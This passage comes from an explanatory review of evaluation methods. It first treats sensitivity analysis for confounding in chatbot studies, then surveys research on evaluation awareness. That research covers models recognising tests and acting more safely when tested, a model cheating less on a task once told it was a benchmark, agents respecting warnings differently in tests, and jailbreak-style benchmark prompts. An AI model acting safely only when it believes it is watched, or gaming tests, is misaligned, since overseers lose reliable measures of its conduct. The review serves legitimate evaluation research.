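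Position has the highest E-value, although hardly anything could confound it, because Lehmann and colleagues asked every question in both orders. They could not assign popularity, and a famous river differs from an obscure one in many ways, including how much the model has read about it. They did balance the three cues and the accuracy of the model's own numerical knowledge against each other, but other differences, even fairly weak ones, could explain an effect with an E-value below 1.6.

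### When a coefficient barely moves

A more common check is to add controls and see whether the coefficient changes. If it hardly changes, researchers often conclude that omitted factors are unlikely to matter. That conclusion is only convincing if the controls were strong enough to change the coefficient.

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example uses a score with a reliability of only 0.05 to control for agreement. The false effect of warmth falls from 0.30 to 0.29. The coefficient looks stable, but the control raises the share of error variance that the regression explains only from 9.0% to 9.5%. Controlling for agreement itself would raise that share to 25% and bring the coefficient to 0.

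Emily Oster's method (2019) takes this into account by comparing the movement of the coefficient with the gain in explained variance. In its simplest, approximate form, the corrected effect is

β₁ − δ × (β₀ − β₁) × (R²_max − R²₁) / (R²₁ − R²₀)

where β₀ and R²₀ are the coefficient and the explained share before adding the controls, and β₁ and R²₁ are the same quantities afterwards. R²_max is the share that a regression with every relevant factor would explain, and δ is the importance of the omitted factors relative to the measured ones. The analyst has to assume R²_max, and usually reports the δ that would bring the effect to zero.

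With the correct R²_max of 25%, the false effect disappears at δ = 1, so omitted factors as important as the terrible score would be enough to explain it. But researchers often set R²_max to 1.3 times R²₁, which is 12.4% here. The effect then disappears only at δ = 5.4, so a completely false result passes the test comfortably.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows how much this choice matters with real data. It analyses 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes between unchanged models to test whether voters had become harsher. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Controlling for the prompts' content and length and for whether the conversation had several turns reduced this only to 1.57 points, but the controls explained just 2% of the variation in votes.

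| Assumed R²_max | δ that removes the trend |
|---|---|
| 0.026 (1.3 times the controlled R²) | 35.9 |
| 0.040 | 10.8 |
| 0.050 | 7.1 |
| 0.100 | 2.7 |

By the formula above, δ would fall below 1 at an R²_max of about 0.23. That is high for individual votes, which are hard to predict even with complete information about the prompt, so the trend would probably remain after accounting for an omitted trait. Chen and colleagues' data on repeat votes are better evidence than the small change in the coefficient. When the same voter judged the same pair of models again, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, which stable differences between voters cannot explain.

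Cinelli and Hazlett show that δ depends on how omitted and measured factors relate to the outcome as well as to the treatment, so δ = 1 doesn't necessarily mean that they are equally related to the treatment, as researchers often assume. In one of their examples, an omitted factor has half the measured factor's effect on both treatment and outcome, and δ is still 1. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), an audit of which comments Reddit's AI search selects for its answers, reports δ values of 2.7 for formality, 3.4 for length and 5.9 for directive language. The formality value therefore doesn't establish that an omitted trait would have to be 2.7 times as closely related to formality as the measured ones. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) adds that there are many ways to define the relative importance of omitted factors, each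 leading to a different check.

### Correlated errors in a mediation analysis

In a mediation analysis, an omitted factor makes the errors of the two regressions correlate. The data cannot reveal this correlation, since fitting the second regression forces its residuals to be unrelated to the mediator. Imai and colleagues therefore assume a value, ρ, and recalculate the indirect effect:

a × (s_Y / s_M) × (r − ρ × √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²)))

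Here a is the treatment's effect on the mediator, s_M and s_Y are the standard deviations of the mediator and the outcome within each condition, and r is their correlation within each condition. When ρ = 0, the formula gives the ordinary estimate. The indirect effect is zero when ρ = r.

In the earlier example of a persuasive chatbot, the number of claims had no effect on attitudes, but participants' interest in the topic produced a false indirect effect of 0.25. The second column below uses the numbers from that example. The third column makes the example more realistic by adding other influences on attitudes, with a variance of 1, and the false effect remains 0.25.

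| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect, original example | Indirect effect, with other influences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.32 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | −0.18 |
| 0.71 | 0 | −0.50 |

In the original example, the analysis would probably have reassured the researcher, because few people would expect a correlation of 0.71 between the errors. The threshold is that high only because nothing except the prompt and the participant's interest affected attitudes. When other factors also affect attitudes, it falls to 0.32. An omitted factor would reach this threshold if it explained half of the variance in claims within each condition and a fifth of the variance in attitudes (√(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.32). Interest in the topic is an obvious candidate, so a careful researcher would not conclude that the claims persuaded participants.

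If the mediator's effect differs between conditions, the analyst may have to assume a separate correlation for each. *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (2026) allows for this, though its illustrations set the two correlations equal. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) uses partial R² values instead, which may be easier to judge than a correlation between errors.

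### Few evaluations report one

Evaluations of language models seem to rarely report formal sensitivity analyses. Such analyses have been uncommon elsewhere too. Of the 64 non-experimental causal studies that three leading political science journals published in 2017, Cinelli and Hazlett found that only four included one. The robustness value in particular would take an evaluator almost no effort to report, and the software that Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett describe in *sensemakr* calculates it.

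In one of the most thorough examples, Kireyev (2026, *RAW*) tested whether users leave after a chatbot refuses a request. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer. Kireyev compared conversations that began with similar prompts, in 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of the combinations, a refusal significantly reduced the chance that the user sent another message, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points.

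The sensitivity measure, Rosenbaum's Γ, is how much a hidden factor would have to multiply the odds of refusal within a matched pair to make the result insignificant. It exceeded 3 in six of the 13 combinations. Kireyev treats results with a Γ of 3 or more as strong and those below 1.5 as only suggestive.

People can end up applying fixed cut-offs like these by habit. If two prompts are identical and the model's settings are the same, only chance decides which one gets a refusal, so a Γ of 1.5 would be more than enough. But Kireyev plots Γ for pairs matched only on a score of how risky the prompt is, and a phrase meant to trick the model into answering could plausibly triple the odds in such a pair. Estimates from these pairs can also be much larger than the main ones, which adjust for the content of the prompt. For Koala 13B, matching on the risk score gave a drop of 16.0 points, while the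 main estimate was 3.1 points and not significant.

An omitted factor can also be the part of a controlled trait that a noisy score misses. In the worked example, if the agreement score has a reliability of 0.7, the missed part of agreement explains 14% of the remaining variance in warmth and 8% of the remaining variance in errors, which is enough to produce the false effect of 0.12. An evaluator who thinks only about traits missing from the list of controls will overlook this factor, because agreement is on the list. A robustness value also does not correct a coefficient that noise in the warmth score has shrunk.

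Kireyev extends the analysis to one kind of measurement error, mistakes by the LLM judge that labelled the refusals. Suppose 60% of users continue after a refusal and 80% would have continued otherwise. The effect would disappear if 1 − 60/80 = 25% of the supposed refusals were really answers and all of those users had left. For the seven significant results, this threshold was between 24% and 51%, at least twice the rate at which a second judge disagreed with the refusal labels. This formula somewhat overestimates the threshold. When Kireyev changed the labels for one version of GPT-4 Turbo and repeated the full analysis, the effect changed sign at 17.6% mislabelled refusals instead of the predicted 31.5%. The lower figure is still 3.9 times the observed disagreement rate.

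## Does recognising a test make a model behave more safely?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, its safety scores will overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use. If the model instead treats the requests as exercises without consequences, the scores may understate its safety. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

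Researchers have compared responses, edited models' reasoning, steered models and retrained them, and they have reached different answers.

### Tests look different from ordinary use

Benchmarks often have a fixed format, concentrate on dangerous topics and contain more openly harmful requests than most users send. Each of these differences could help a model recognise a test and could also change its answer directly. For example, a blunt request for bomb-making instructions looks like a test and is easy to refuse.

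*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of format in 37 open-weight models. The models first had to tell evaluations from ordinary use in 500 conversations. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random ordinary conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Qwen3 14B, scored 0.714, and people scored 0.819.

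The researchers then used 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, so that some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions and some evaluations looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Gemma and some other models had been classifying nearly everything in a benchmark format as an evaluation. Across models, scores on the two tasks were not significantly correlated (−0.18). A study relating scores on the first task to safety would therefore mostly measure sensitivity to format.

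Nayan and colleagues also sent 200 harmful requests to 35 models with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests without any framing, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Because the "real" framing reduced compliance slightly more than the "graded" one, the reduction may not come from awareness of a test. Both statements may simply signal that the answer matters.

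### Responses that mention a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes remarks such as "The user might be testing me". *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026), published by the AI company Goodfire, used an LLM judge to find such remarks in responses to about 19 benchmarks. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) summarises the result, reporting that roughly 3 to 6% of responses mentioned a test and that these refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often.

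Even if the remarks caused the whole difference, they would raise the overall refusal rate by at most 0.06 × 18 = 1.1 points. The distortion could be larger only on a benchmark where models mention tests more often, or if recognising a test also affects models that don't mention it.

The difference could also come from the prompts. Suppose half of the prompts in a benchmark are blunt and half are subtle, and mentioning a test has no effect:

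- For blunt prompts, 20% of responses mention a test and 80% are refusals.
- For subtle prompts, 5% mention a test and 30% are refusals.

The refusal rate is then 70% among responses that mention a test and 53% among the others. This false effect of 17 points is close to the top of the published range.

Bharadwaj and Kirk avoided this problem by comparing responses to the same question at many points in the training of Olmo 3.1, an open model whose developer publishes intermediate versions. The difference in refusals varied a lot from one version to the next. It generally grew during reinforcement learning, the final stage, but the data were too noisy for a precise estimate.

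Comparing responses to the same question may miss much of the effect of recognising a test. *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* (Aranguri, 2026) measured how likely the model Kimi K2.5 was to write "The user might be testing" at each point in its reasoning, whether or not it did. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of requests that threaten public safety, whether the prompt ever led to a remark about testing explained 24.9% of the variance in this measure. Whether the individual response contained such a remark explained only 0.4%. Two responses to the same prompt can therefore differ in whether the model wrote the remark, even though it was about equally inclined to write it in both. If that inclination reflects recognition of the test, comparing the responses holds most of the recognition fixed and estimates only the effect of writing the remark.

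### Editing the reasoning

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, studied eight open-weight models on four benchmarks, covering harmful requests, misaligned actions, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They used three designs:

1. They ran each prompt ten times and compared the most common answer among responses that mentioned a test with the most common answer among those that didn't.
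2. They inserted a remark about testing into reasoning that had none and let the model continue. In the control condition, they inserted a self-reflective remark that had nothing to do with testing.
3. They cut the reasoning just before the first remark about testing and regenerated it until the model finished without one. In the control condition, they regenerated it from just after the remark.

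In the first design, answers shifted by at most 3.7 percentage points. Effects were also small in the other two designs. The effect size was at most 0.06 for inserting a remark a third of the way through and at most 0.12 for removing one, on a scale where 0.1 is conventionally considered small and 0.3 medium.

Inserting the remark at the start of the reasoning had a larger effect, making noncommittal answers to the political questions 11.3 points more common. Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. If so, the remark is partly a result of the answer. Some large changes are also not visible in the averages. GPT-OSS-120B moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while other models that changed became noncommittal.

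Aranguri and Bloom reached the opposite conclusion for Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, where they found that remarks about testing caused more refusals. They had the model continue its reasoning from just before and just after such a remark, and compared the results. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, tried the same comparison with Qwen3 32B, but the model wrote a similar remark in 66% of the continuations from before the original one, so the two conditions were too similar to compare.

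A model may also still recognise a test after its remarks about testing are removed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, an optional feature of Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. After they removed every detectable remark about testing from the reasoning, a gap of 7.0% remained in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller replication. If removing remarks has little effect on behaviour, as in the third design, that is therefore weak evidence that recognition has little effect.

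### What the model thinks the test is for

Zhuang and Aranguri also separated remarks about a test of capabilities, such as following instructions, from remarks about a test of safety, such as respecting limits. They took the 55 FORTRESS prompts that most often led to remarks about testing and collected up to 500 gradable responses to each from Qwen3 32B.

| What the reasoning mentions | Responses | Refusal rate |
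|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of capabilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of unspecified purpose | 1,103 | 77.2% |

Prompts explain part of these differences, but a large gap remained when Zhuang and Aranguri compared responses to the same prompts. The model complied in 57.3% of responses that mentioned a capability test and 25.2% of those that mentioned a safety test.

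In the table, both kinds of remark go with more refusals than no remark at all. The paper describes their relationships with refusal as opposite, which is true only in comparison with an average remark about testing.

To test causation, the researchers inserted different remarks into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. They emphasise a 21.9-point difference between remarks about a test of the model's "ability to refuse" and remarks about a test of its ability to follow complex instructions. The paper's results section reports that safety remarks raised compliance, but its discussion reports that they raised refusals. The discussion matches the table and is probably correct. However, the "ability to refuse" remark mentions refusal as well as a test, so a control remark that mentioned refusal but no test would help separate their effects.

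The mix of remarks matters when an intervention treats awareness as one trait. Steering Qwen3 32B towards awareness raised the share of capability remarks among all remarks about testing from 28.9% to 57.0%, and lowered the share of safety remarks from 43.9% to 19.4%. If each kind kept its refusal rate from the table, the new mix alone would reduce refusals among aware responses from about 66% to 54%. A similar shift might explain why harmful requests succeeded 7.5 points more often when Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards "evaluation". Another possible reason is that a model may comply more readily when real consequences seem absent, as Abdelnabi and Salem note in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*.

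A study at OpenAI suggests that an agent's behaviour also depends on the purpose it attributes to a test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of respecting warnings and in similar situations from real coding sessions. The models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones, but they respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. When a model correctly identified what the test measured, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it misidentified the test as one of resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs, which could be a reason to ignore a warning, it succeeded 22.8% of the time.

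These figures are correlational. The test and the real sessions matched only approximately, and a clearly worded warning could make both the test's purpose easier to guess and the warning easier to follow. Even so, a single "effect of awareness" would be a poor summary of this study or the one on Qwen.

### Safer scores without any mention of a test

In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed. Heidari and colleagues report that these models scored safer on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning a test. Stated awareness cannot have mediated this effect, because the training did not produce any. The models may have recognised the tests silently, or the documents may have changed something else, for instance by repeatedly associating harmful requests with refusal.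 The higher scores alone therefore do not establish silent recognition.

Researchers can look for unstated recognition of a test in a model's activations, but the results are difficult to validate. Heidari and colleagues found a direction in the activations of six open-weight models that distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Its correlation with stated awareness on individual prompts never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. The absence of remarks about testing is therefore weak evidence of what a model represents internally. The internal measure is also confounded, because the two sets of prompts differed in topic, style and length.

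### Models, outcomes and definitions

Differences between models cannot fully explain why Aranguri and Bloom disagree with Knecht and colleagues, because both studies tested Kimi K2.5. Knecht and colleagues found almost no change on harmful requests in seven of their eight models, including Kimi K2.5. The exception was Qwen3 32B.

The choice of benchmark is a more likely reason for the disagreement. Knecht and colleagues used requests without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals), and the models already gave few harmful answers, so awareness could not make them much safer. FORTRESS uses adversarial wording, and Qwen3 32B refused only about a third of the selected prompts when it did not mention a test. One study also scored harmfulness from 0 to 4, while the other measured refusals. Testing Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS with the control remarks from Knecht and colleagues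 would show how much of the disagreement comes from the benchmark.

Even within one experiment, the answer can depend on whether evaluators count refusals or compliance. When Nayan and colleagues described tasks to a small DeepSeek model as hypothetical instead of real, its rate of clear refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%. An evaluator who counted only refusals would conclude that the model became less safe. But its compliance rate only rose from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers.

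Small effects found in earlier open-weight models may not hold for current frontier models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often Anthropic's models cheated on a task that made cheating easy. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%, so the added text alone does not explain the larger drop unless the newer model is more sensitive to wording in general. The result is tentative. It comes from one task, and the line may also have implied that conduct counted for more than the score.

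The studies also define "awareness" differently: as a remark in the model's reasoning, a statement in the prompt, a direction in the activations, or knowledge from training documents. Any one of these could affect behaviour even if the others don't.

Even under the most common definition, which counts a model as recognising a test if it remarks on testing, results depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Heidari and colleagues had responses from the trained versions of Olmo 3 scored twice. About 3 to 6% of responses scored above zero on a cautious scale from 0 to 3, compared with 57 to 67% on a scale from 0 to 100. The two sets of scores agreed little more often than they would by chance, so two studies using different scales could classify most of the same responses differently.
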